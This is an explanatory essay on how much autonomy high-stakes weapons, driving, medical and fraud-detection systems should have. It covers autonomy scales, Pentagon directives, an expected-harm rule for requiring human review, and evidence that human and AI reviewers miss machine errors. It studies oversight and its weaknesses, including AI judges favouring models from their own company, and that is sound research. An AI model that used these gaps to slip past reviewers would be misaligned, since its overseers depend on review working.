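# How much autonomy military and civilian decision systems should have when the stakes are high

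## What does it mean for a machine to decide, and how is its autonomy measured?

In engineering, autonomy is a system's capacity, once started, to carry out a decision without a person's input at that moment. A household thermostat has a little autonomy. Naval guns that shoot down incoming missiles and driverless cars that carry passengers through cities also have it. Armed forces, regulators, hospitals and courts must decide how much autonomy to allow. They find this hardest when the stakes are high, meaning that an error can kill, injure, ruin or imprison people, or start or widen a war. Engineers working on undersea vehicles drew up the best-known scale of autonomy in 1978. Governments held their first multilateral discussions of autonomous weapons in 2014, under the United Nations convention that restricts blinding lasers and incendiary weapons.

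Much of the dispute since then has been about what "autonomous" means. Two people who agree on every fact about a machine can still disagree about whether it is autonomous, if one means how clever it is and the other means whether anybody can stop it.

### The decision chain

To make a decision, a person or machine gathers information, analyses it, chooses an option and acts on it. Engineers call this sequence a decision chain. The examples below show the chain for a ship's close-in defensive gun, such as the US Navy's Phalanx, and for a driverless car with a pedestrian at the kerb.

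| Step | Ship's defensive gun | Driverless car |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Radar picks up an object approaching the ship | Cameras, radar and laser sensors register a shape at the kerb |
| Analyse | Software computes the object's speed and course and whether it will hit the ship | Software classifies the shape as a pedestrian and predicts that she will step out |
| Choose | The object meets the criteria for a threat, and the software assigns the gun to it | Planning software compares braking with changing lane and settles on braking |
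| Act | The gun turns, fires and corrects its aim | The brakes come on |

No person acts in any of those eight cells, but people made many of the choices beforehand. The crew switched the gun to automatic, and somebody set the speeds and courses that count as a threat. The car's operator chose the streets and weather in which it may drive, and the passenger chose where to go. These places, times, targets and conditions are a system's operating limits, and they contain much of what a layperson would call the decision. Williams and Scharre, in *Autonomous Systems*, a volume for NATO policymakers, also use the example of a passenger choosing the destination to argue that a self-driving car is autonomous only in some functions. The volume recommends replacing the term "autonomous systems" with "systems with autonomous functions".

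Some philosophers would remove the word "choose" from the table. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that machines cannot be said to decide, choose or act at all, and merely "execute processes" in line with their programming or construction. Their view has some merit, since nobody should attribute intentions to the gun, and calling it the decider can draw attention away from whoever set its criteria. Still, after the crew flips the switch, the gun's own processing, rather than a person, determines which objects it shoots at. In this minimal sense, a machine decides whenever its own processing determines which of several actions follows. This does not imply consciousness or free will.

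### Ten levels and three positions

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, wanted to know how a human operator should share work with a computer when the two of them run a vehicle and its mechanical arms deep under water. Their table of ten levels ran to three pages. Most later writers use a shortened form, roughly this one:

| Level | Who does what |
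|---|---|
| 1 | The person does everything without help |
| 2 | The computer lists the options |
| 3 | The computer narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | The computer recommends one option |
| 5 | The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | The computer acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | The computer acts, and informs the person only on request |
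| 9 | The computer acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it |
| 10 | The computer acts and leaves the person out altogether |

Military writers usually reduce the scale to three categories. A person is in the loop if the system needs approval for each act, as it does up to level 5. A person is on the loop if the system acts unless the person watching stops it, as at level 6. A person is out of the loop if no one can intervene in time. Levels 7 to 10 mostly fall into this last category because the person learns of the act afterwards or never.

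Whether a person is on the loop depends more on having time to intervene than on having a stop button. An officer with ten seconds to press the button is on the loop, but one with half a second is, for practical purposes, not. Wood and Rebera object to both supervised arrangements on the grounds that people may not understand the system, may be unable to follow every step, or may be too slow, as any human would be in high-frequency share trading. Many critics therefore ask for "meaningful human control", which requires people to understand and influence the system as well as have a place in or on the loop.

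### Why one number misleads

The ten levels measure different things at different points on the scale. Levels 2 to 4 grade how much the computer contributes to a choice, while levels 5 and 6 deal with permission. From level 7 up, the levels differ only in what the person is told about the decision. No level records who gathered the information. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than anyone expected.

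In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) set out the standard model, which grades four functions separately from low to high: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. They wanted an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They considered this choice important because automation not only takes over tasks but also changes what the people around it do.

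Suppose each function gets a score from 1 to 10. A program that flags suspicious patches on chest scans, leaving diagnosis and treatment to a doctor, might score 10, 10, 1, 1. A pump that calculates and delivers a drug dose from readings that a nurse takes, interprets and types in might score 1, 1, 10, 10. Both average 5.5, so the average doesn't distinguish them, even though they need different safeguards. The scan reader does harm by misleading a doctor, who has a chance to notice the error and so needs to read its results sceptically. The pump needs a check on its inputs because it does harm by acting immediately on a mistyped figure. If the crew of the ship's gun sets it to wait for a human order, it has a third profile, with automatic detection and analysis but manual firing.

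A single number for autonomy also tends to hide how sophisticated a machine is. Williams and Scharre separate the relationship of command between person and machine, the sophistication of the machine's processing, and the kind of task it performs, and argue that these vary independently. A simple machine can operate without any human control, while a very capable one can wait for permission at every step. Yet some official definitions tie autonomy to sophistication. One recorded in their volume requires a system to understand "higher-level intent and direction". The ship's gun would fail that test even while firing without anyone's approval, so someone relying on the definition could own the gun and truthfully deny owning any autonomous weapons.

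The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) reports that a task force of outside advisers reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of "levels of autonomy" and found them counter-productive for designers. One objection was that a single level can't describe a whole vehicle. A mission consists of many functions running at once, some of which need a person while others do not, so an aircraft can be at several levels at once and at different ones an hour later. The task force also objected that when a programme treats the levels as a road map, engineers concentrate on the machine and neglect how it and its operator work together. The result is a set of separate functions that cope badly with surprises.

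The task force wanted the Pentagon to abandon levels of autonomy and have designers state which mental tasks the computer handles and which a person handles, for each phase of a mission and each rank from vehicle operator to mission commander. It also wanted the trade-offs made explicit. For example, tuning a system to perform best in familiar situations makes it more brittle in unfamiliar ones. This is sound advice for designers, but it is less useful to regulators and legislatures, which eventually need a threshold that separates one group of cases from another.

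### Where levels survive: the driving scale

Carmakers and road regulators still use levels of automation, which SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines in its standard J3016. At level 0 the driver does all the sustained driving, though the car may give warnings or brake in an emergency. At level 1 the system handles either steering or speed, and at level 2 it handles both while the driver watches the road. At level 3 the system drives under set conditions, and the person may look away but must take over when the system signals. A level 4 system needs nobody to take over within its operating limits and can bring the car to a safe stop by itself. A level 5 system can do the same on any road that a human driver could manage.

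This ladder is more consistent than the undersea one because its levels depend almost entirely on who has to watch the road and who takes over when something goes wrong. The standard also assigns the level to the feature in use, not to the car, which answers part of the Defense Science Board's objection. In terms of the loop, a level 2 driver is on it and a level 4 passenger is out of it. But the level doesn't measure how wide the operating limits are, or how safely the system drives within them. A shuttle that circles one car park and a taxi fleet that covers a city can both be level 4.

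### Who selects the target

Four months after the Defense Science Board's report, the Pentagon issued its first policy on autonomous weapons, which did not use a ladder of autonomy levels. The current version, the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, classifies weapons by whether the system or an operator selects the targets. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can "select and engage targets" without further operator input. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It may find, track and prioritise possible targets, time the shot and home in by itself, as long as the operator keeps control over the selection.

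Under the directive, a weapon that fires by itself still counts as autonomous when an operator stands ready to stop it; the department calls it "operator-supervised". The ship's gun in automatic mode is therefore an autonomous weapon, even with a human on the loop. Unlike semi-autonomous weapons, autonomous weapons need senior officials' approval, except for a few mainly defensive uses.

The boundary is not always clear. A "specific target group" can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a type of tank in general. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a 2026 article on the law-and-security website Just Security, tests this with a swarm of drones sent against a formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not settle whether the swarm may then hunt them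 down one at a time. The operator selected a formation that no longer exists, and if the drones pick out whatever tanks they find nearby, it is hard to see how the original selection still covers them.

An inspector cannot always tell a system's category from its hardware. The American company Anduril makes a drone, the Altius, that can reportedly run a whole mission by itself, and has marketed it with an operator on the loop. But an operator makes the final decision on each target, according to a 2023 interview with the firm's chief executive that Just Security cites. The same drone could fall into either category, depending on its software settings and that day's orders.

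### Whether software can be a weapon

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The order sharpened an argument about what the definition should apply to. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the lethal choice is moving from the munition, which people tend to picture, to the software that commands it. That software merges sensor feeds, assigns targets and determines what to strike and when. CSIS would therefore count as an autonomous weapon any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is built into a munition or runs as software that commands one.

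Suppose a program picks a target and sends its coordinates to a drone that can only fly to them and detonate. Together they do exactly what the directive's definition describes. Judged separately, each may fall outside it, because the drone doesn't select the target and the program doesn't fire anything, and the directive exempts autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". CSIS is surely right that the test should be what the systems do. An exemption that depends on how a contractor packages its products is worth closing. The existing wording could be read to cover the pair as a single weapon system, but the directive leaves the meaning of "weapon system" to a separate Pentagon dictionary.

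CSIS then goes further and would include any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". This much larger class could include a program that schedules fuel deliveries, and would certainly include decision-support systems, which recommend actions that a person then formally takes. Just Security is more cautious. It says the definitions need to be clarified, not replaced, and leaves open where AI agents that propose courses of action to a commander belong.

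Software that recommends targets is the harder case, and neither definition of an autonomous weapon settles it. If a program produces a list of targets and an officer approves each one, the officer has selected them and the strike is semi-autonomous at most, whether she spent an hour on each name or a few seconds. No definition of the machine will include that difference, because it lies in how people use the software.

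### What makes a decision high-stakes

None of these scales measures what happens if the machine is wrong. In Williams and Scharre's comparison, a mine and a toaster both run on a simple mechanical switch, and both have humans out of the loop once activated, but a mine that goes off at the wrong time can kill someone.

High-stakes decisions differ in how severe an error would be, and also in whether someone can discover and undo the error before the harm is complete. A bank that wrongly freezes an account can unfreeze it the next day, though the customer may have missed the rent by then. A court can release someone it wrongly imprisoned but cannot give back the years, and nobody can recall a shell after it has been fired. A grave decision with a working appeal process may therefore be safer to automate than a less serious one without.

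A fault in driving software is present in every car that runs it and will recur in the same circumstances until somebody fixes it, whereas a tired driver makes a mistake in only one car. In a military crisis, even a single error can draw a country into war, if a ship's gun shoots down one of its aircraft.

When the people who benefit from delegating a decision are not the ones its errors would harm, their willingness to accept the risk is poor evidence that the risk is acceptable. A driverless taxi can hit pedestrians who, unlike its passengers, did not choose to use it. A ship's gun protects its own crew, but a mistaken shot hits someone else.

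All of this applies to inaction as well. If the gun does not fire at a real missile, sailors die, and their deaths are as irreversible as those of passengers on an airliner shot down by mistake. The Department of Defense accounts for this in its definition of failure, under which reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level does not mean minimizing the risk by never firing.

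## When is it better not to wait for a person's approval?

Requiring a person's approval prevents some wrongful acts but also blocks or delays some right ones. Which effect is larger depends on quantities that people can estimate, at least roughly. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) sets out a way to choose between a human and an automatic system for detecting failures. The method uses how often each misses real failures and raises false alarms, the harm from wrong decisions and the benefit from right ones, and the probability of a failure. Multiplying the net harm of each outcome by its probability and adding the results gives an expected net harm for the human and one for the machine. The better choice is the one with the lower total.

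Today the choice is more often whether a machine should act on its own alarms or wait for a reviewer to approve them. The method still applies with little change.

### The rule

Suppose a machine checks a stream of cases for some threat, such as a missile or a fraudulent claim, and acts when it detects one. Let p be the chance that a given case contains a real threat. The machine detects a share h of the real threats (its hit rate) and raises an alarm in a share f of the harmless cases (its false-alarm rate). A missed threat causes harm M, and a wrongful act causes harm F.

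If the machine acts alone, its false alarms cost (1 − p)·f·F per case on average. A reviewer who blocks a share c of them saves (1 − p)·f·c·F. But she also blocks, or delays until it is too late, a share v of the true alarms, and this costs p·h·v·M. Threats that the machine overlooks never reach her, so they cost the same with or without her and drop out of the comparison. Review therefore pays when

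(1 − p) · f · c · F > p · h · v · M + the cost of reviewing.

Reviewing a draft takes paid time and delays everything else in the queue. *Queue & AI* (2026), a mathematical model of people checking AI drafts, includes both. In the model, a draft isn't worth the time it takes to check if its risk of error is below a certain level.

If reviewing is free, the rule is simply that c/v must exceed the number of true alarms per false alarm, multiplied by M/F. A reviewer who approves at random blocks true and false alarms at the same rate, so her c/v is 1. She helps only if acting on the alarms does more harm than good overall, but then switching the machine off would help more.

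To use the rule, an organisation has to measure its reviewers as well as its machine. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends recording how often reviewers accept the machine's errors and how often they change outputs that were right. Those two rates give c and most of v, but v also has to include approvals that come too late.

### Three illustrative cases

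The figures below are illustrative, with F and M set to 1 and the cost of reviewing set to zero. A case is one approaching object for the gun, one period of monitoring for the nuclear warning system, and one claim for the fraud program.

| | Ship's defensive gun | Nuclear warning | Benefit-fraud flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance the threat is real (p) | 0.5 | 0.000001 | 0.07 |
| Hit rate (h) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.8 |
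| False-alarm rate (f) | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| False alarms the reviewer blocks (c) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| True alarms she blocks or delays too long (v) | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Harm that review prevents | 0.005 | 0.00009 | 0.056 |
| Harm that review causes | 0.285 | 0.00000005 | 0.0056 |
| Does review pay? | No | Yes | Yes |

For the gun, review causes 57 times as much harm as it prevents, mainly because an officer with only a few seconds to decide will often approve too late. This result depends heavily on p, though. If the same ship, with the same gun and crew, sailed into peaceful waters full of airliners, review would prevent more harm than it causes once fewer than about 1.7% of approaching objects were real threats. Whether to switch the gun to automatic therefore depends on where the ship is, as well as on how accurate the machine is.

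The nuclear system is wrong in only one monitoring period in 10,000, but real attacks are so rare that its false alarms outnumber true ones by about 105 to one. A human reviewer prevents roughly 1,900 times as much harm as she causes. But if she catches nine false alarms in ten, there are still about eleven mistaken launches for every justified one. On these figures, it would be better not to launch on such warnings at all.

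More than three in five of the claimants whom the fraud program flags are innocent. A caseworker who blocks 60% of the false flags prevents ten times as much harm as she causes. If c, the share she blocks, falls to 0.05 because she has too many files or has come to trust the program, her review prevents only 0.0047 in harm, which is less than it causes. Review breaks even when c is about 0.06, so whether to require it depends on how well people catch a machine's mistakes in practice, which experimenters have measured.

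A poor reviewer doesn't justify letting the program act alone. With no program, undetected fraud costs 0.07 per claim. If the program acts alone, the cost rises to 0.107, because its wrongful penalties cost more than the fraud it stops. With the attentive caseworker, the cost is 0.057. An agency that can't provide a reviewer who does the job should therefore drop the program. People who argue for autonomy only by showing that reviewers are poor often overlook the option of having no program.

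### Judgment at design time

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on generative models that write and test software, gives a practical rule for cases like the gun's. If there is less time than a competent reviewer needs, people should make the judgment beforehand by setting limits, and the system should act within them without waiting for approval.

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, defends this approach for war in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. In his example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and soldiers spot one but have only weak cues to go on, such as how it moves and how close it is to known threats. Santoro argues that if these cues are systematic enough to guide a soldier, engineers can build them into a model. He thinks doctrine and rules of engagement should specify how many missed threats to accept in order to spare civilians, so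 that a frightened soldier doesn't have to decide on the spot. Operators would monitor the system's overall pattern of engagements for drift and step in if it broke down, instead of second-guessing single decisions.

Designers of a collision avoidance system can weigh false alarms against collisions years before a flight, so that nobody has to do it in the cockpit. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes ACAS X, which instructs pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The designers assign a large penalty to a near collision, a small one to each alert, and further penalties to reversing an instruction or demanding a steeper climb. They also build a statistical model of where the two aircraft may go next. A computer then works backwards from the moment of possible collision to find the action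 with the lowest expected penalty for each of up to ten million combinations of position and speed. This takes about ten minutes on a desktop machine. In flight, the system looks up the answer once a second.

The same article shows how such a design can fail when the people who set its rules in advance overlook something. In 2002 two airliners collided over Überlingen in Germany. Both carried the older system, TCAS, which told one to climb and the other to descend. One pilot instead followed a contradictory instruction from the air traffic controller. The TCAS logic relied on pilots complying, and it did not reverse its instruction to the other crew. A reversal would have prevented the collision.

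White vans are a harder problem than aircraft. Aircraft obey known physics, and Kochenderfer and colleagues could test their approach on recorded radar data. No comparable record exists for vans in a war zone, and their drivers adapt. Santoro's case is strongest when the operator has "no more information than the system itself possesses", as when an officer is looking at the same screen. It is much weaker when a soldier can stop the van or ask someone in the village. A reviewer who can bring in new facts may have a high c even if she is slower and less consistent than the software.

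Santoro also answers the objection that combat is too novel for any model. He asks why one person under extreme pressure would do better in a situation that a model trained on extensive data can't handle. The person might not identify the van any better, but she may notice that she doesn't know what she is looking at and hold fire, which a machine needs a separate mechanism to do.

### Where the sum misleads

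The rule counts delay only as a loss, but waiting often brings information, such as another radar sweep or a returned phone call. That information is useless if it arrives after an irreversible act. When the case for acting immediately is narrow, it may therefore be better to wait if the act is permanent and better evidence is about to arrive. This makes little difference for the gun, since being hit by a missile is permanent too, but it matters a good deal for a benefit office, which can pay a suspected claimant for another week and recover the money later.

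Averages are also a poor guide to a choice that someone may make only once. Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss criteria other than expected value. One familiar criterion in decision theory is to pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This favours caution when only one of the possible errors is catastrophic.

Some of the inputs are guesses. Nobody has data on how often surprise nuclear attacks happen, so one in a million is just a small number. With the other nuclear figures held fixed, review does more harm than good once p rises above about one in 500. In a severe crisis, officials might well think the danger is greater than that, and under the rule they would then remove the reviewer. But strange radar returns and false reports are also most likely in a crisis, so f would be higher than in peacetime tests. I take this as a reason to distrust the rule for nuclear launch rather than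 to launch faster.

Engineers measure f on ordinary traffic, but enemies and fraudsters choose the machine's inputs. A gun with a 2% false-alarm rate may fire every time someone presents one particular decoy, and an enemy who discovers the decoy will use it again. Fraudsters learn which claims pass, so h falls. People can be deceived too, but a trick that works on one officer may fail on the next, whereas it will probably work on every copy of a program. Some critics hold that a machine should never kill or sentence anyone, whatever the result of the weighing.

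### Errors that happen together

In a fleet of 10,000 driverless cars, each car might have a one in 10,000 chance of a serious error on any given day. If the errors are independent, the fleet has about one a day, and a small team can deal with it. If the same rare condition causes every car to err, all 10,000 fail on the same day, about once every 27 years on average. The expected number of errors is the same in both cases, so the rule gives the same answer for both.

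Buying models from several suppliers may not do much to stop them from failing together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports the same pattern in simulated financial markets, where two highly capable models from different companies failed together more than two weak models from one company. It cites as a precedent the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading algorithms with similar rules of thumb briefly wiped out nearly $1 trillion in market value.

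This matters for anyone who hopes to replace the human reviewer with a second AI, because the second model will tend to approve mistakes it would have made itself, which lowers c. Kim and colleagues found this when they used language models to mark other models' answers. The markers gave weaker models too much credit, especially models from the marker's own company.

Shared errors also make it harder for a wrongly rejected person to get a loan or job elsewhere, as *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) points out. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so errors don't explain the whole gap. But an applicant whom the models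 misjudge has far fewer second chances than if the firms judged independently.

Within a single system, one error can also cause the next. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models an AI agent whose unreviewed mistakes feed into its later actions, so the larger the share of actions that go unreviewed, the more dangerous each one becomes. This effect can make partial review the best policy, whereas without it the best policy is to review everything or nothing. In one example, where the basic harm from an unreviewed action is a third as large as the burden of reviewing it, the best policy is to review about a fifth of the actions.

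### Handing over the hard cases

*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019) argues against using overall averages to decide which fifth of cases a person should check, since an algorithm that beats people on average may do much worse than them on particular cases. The simplest alternative is to set two probability thresholds. In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026), the program accepts cases above the higher threshold, rejects those below the lower one, and sends the rest to a person. The calculation assumes that this person makes no mistakes.

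Learning to defer drops that assumption. Engineers train a model both to answer and to recognise when an expert would probably do better. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gave the method much of its present mathematical form. Handing over is, in effect, one more answer the model can give. Training penalises the model for its own wrong answers and for handing over cases that the expert gets wrong. Ideally, it then hands over a case exactly when the expert's chance of being right is at least as high as its own. For example, the model reads a scan itself if it has a 95% chance of being correct and the radiologist has a 90% chance, but hands the scan over if the figures are 60% and 85%.

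Handing decisions to an expert improves accuracy only if she is more accurate than the model on the cases she receives. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) tested a model that judged whether the Columbia River was too warm for salmon on a given day. The model was right on 92.7% of days overall and on about 93% of the days it handed over. A simulated reviewer with 90% accuracy lowered the combined accuracy to 91.3%, while one with 95% accuracy raised it to 93.6%. The model handed over many days it would have got right because the researchers treated a missed warm day as 100 times as bad as having to do a review. With that weighting, even a 1% risk of a miss justifies a check by a perfect reviewer.

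An expert's accuracy can also change during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose rate of correctly clearing healthy patients fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. Most methods for deciding when a model should defer to an expert assume that the expert's accuracy is constant. The paper's method tracks the expert's recent record and gives the model more cases as the expert tires. On chest X-rays, it raised a standard accuracy score, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, from 0.792 to 0.836. The researchers simulated the experts and exaggerated their fatigue to make differences between the methods clearer, so the gain in a real hospital would probably be smaller.

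### Unfamiliar conditions

Deferral works only if the model's estimate of its own reliability is accurate, and that estimate is based on the conditions in which engineers trained and tested the model. When Yu and colleagues moved their river model to ten other measuring stations without retraining it, its error rates ranged from 33.6% to 82.8%. The model was often confident when it was wrong, so a standard rule that hands over cases when confidence is low passed on only 8.2% to 35.6% of them.

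The researchers also tried a safeguard that compares each day's readings with the training data and hands any day that looks too different to a reviewer. It flagged every day at every station. With a perfect reviewer who had unlimited time, this was the cheapest policy at eight of the ten stations. But when the researchers fixed the share of days a reviewer could see, the safeguard did about as well as the confidence rule. It could detect that the river was unfamiliar, but not which days the model would get wrong. A system that relies on such a check needs either enough people to take over everything at once or a safe way to stop.

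On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and disrupted the city's driverless taxis. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but sometimes ask a person to confirm the safest choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, and so many asked for confirmation at once that replies were delayed, which added to the traffic jams. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage also knocked out mobile networks. In the rule, v therefore rises with the number of machines that need the reviewer at the same moment, rather than being a fixed property of the reviewer. Stopping is also not a safe fallback when stopped cars block the road.

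Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they could proceed "more decisively", meaning with fewer requests for help. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the fault lay in how Waymo managed its operations, and that it should have suspended the service as soon as the cars started having trouble. Waymo's remedy removes the queue, but it depends on the cars being right about dark junctions in the next outage too. Suspending the service would leave passengers to find another way home, and someone would have to notice within minutes that conditions in the city were outside the system's operating limits.

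## How well do people catch a machine's mistakes?

A rule that requires a person to approve a machine's decisions assumes that the person will stop most of the bad ones. In the delegation rule, this means c, the share of false alarms a reviewer blocks, is high. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 laws, policies and guidance documents that call for such oversight and found that they rarely cite evidence that it works.

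Psychologists began testing how well people in cockpits and control rooms catch a machine's mistakes long before today's AI. People catch some mistakes, but often fewer than they think, and they also overrule machines that are right.

### Bias, attention and skill

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. A radiologist makes an error of commission if she reports a tumour in healthy tissue because the software marked it, and an error of omission if she misses a visible tumour because the software marked nothing.

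People also stop watching closely. In her 1983 essay "Ironies of Automation", the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge noted that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens, which is the job automation creates. In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they traced both automation bias and slack monitoring to how people divide limited attention. Someone with three other tasks checks the machine less, which does no harm as long as the machine is right. Green cites the same review as finding that the bias persists after training, and even after explicit instructions to verify.

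More accurate machines can make this worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes a 2016 review which found that people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Halving a machine's error rate may therefore also lower the share of its remaining mistakes that reviewers catch.

In Bainbridge's best-known irony, designers automate the routine work and leave the operator to take over when something goes wrong, but the routine work was what kept her in practice. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a possible case in colonoscopy. In examinations done without AI, doctors found precancerous growths 28.4% of the time before they began using AI routinely and 22.4% of the time afterwards. Sánchez treats this as a signal rather than proof, because something else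 may have changed between the two periods the study compared.

### Advice about enemy aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest of the experiments on national-security tasks, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or enemy from its wings and tail, with some of these features partly or wholly hidden. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst, described to them as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could keep or change their answer.

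How often people switched answers after AI advice depended on how much they knew about AI. The predicted rate was 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience, rose to 25% in the middle of the range and fell to 16% at the top. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence among beginners, who know enough to trust AI but not enough to see its limits. Because some of the advice was right, these rates show which groups relied on AI more but not whether any group relied on it too much.

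Kahn and colleagues came closer to measuring over-reliance. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where participants could work out the answer from the picture, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of all trials and the civilians in 9.0%. Counting only the trials in which the advice was wrong, the adjusted rates were 8.3% and 18.2%. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the AI was well tested as when it was still in testing, while the young civilians switched at nearly the same rate for both.

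The paper attributes the gap to military education and exposure to AI, though its results can't prove this. The cadets scored much higher in the practice rounds, 77% against 52%, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would make distrust a much bigger problem than trust. This figure is doubtful because it seems to include people who agreed with the AI from the start. They counted anyone who kept their answer as rejecting the advice, and their total of 1,592 civilian trials is close to the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, about 1,560. Distrust can still be deadly, as in the paper's example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting correct output from the ship's combat system.

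### Are two heads better than one?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, how well an AI performed alone, and how well the two performed together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, which is measured in standard deviations, with 0.2 considered small and 0.5 medium.

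People working with an AI beat people alone by 0.64, but did worse than the better of the two partners by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). On tasks where people chose among fixed options, the loss was 0.27. Results varied widely, and much of the variation depended on whether the people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

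In one experiment, people working alone were right 55% of the time when spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In classifying birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the pair 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer over the machine's.

This is a problem for oversight rules, since agencies usually buy a machine because it outperforms their staff. But these experiments measured average performance, and a reviewer who lowers the average slightly may still be worth having if she stops the rare error that kills someone. The experiments also tested systems that are now several generations old.

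### Checking current models

Studies of language models have mostly found the same pattern. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two later randomised trials, from 2025 and 2026, in which doctors did better with a model's help than without it but did not reliably beat the model alone.

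Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 doctors working in dermatology 16 exam-style questions each. The doctors answered alone, then saw the answer and cited sources of an AI system called CORA, and could revise. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The paper's counts also make it possible to work out how the doctors did as a check on CORA:

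| | CORA right | CORA wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's final answer right | 577 | 31 | 608 |
| Doctor's final answer wrong | 67 | 61 | 128 |
| Total | 644 | 92 | 736 |

CORA alone would have scored 87.5%, about five points more than the doctors who used it. The doctors avoided 34% of its errors and answered incorrectly on only 10% of the questions it got right. But CORA was right seven times as often as it was wrong, so they avoided 31 errors and added 67. They were answering exam questions, so they couldn't examine the patient or order a test as they could have in a clinic.

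Programmers can test the code they are checking, but they still miss many defects. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six small tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks. The researchers had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects, or 39%. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

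Skill at the underlying task mattered more than experience with AI agents, which made no measurable difference. Advanced Python programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects, while beginners fixed 17%. The exact figures are uncertain because the groups included only seven advanced programmers and six beginners.

Not every study finds heavy deference. In a trial of AI-assisted lung pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and its error misled pathologists into adopting it in only 12 of those. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in working clinics, found no signs that doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes. The second result is weaker evidence of good checking, since doctors who ignored the chatbot would also have shown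 no signs of copying.

### Does a weak check do harm?

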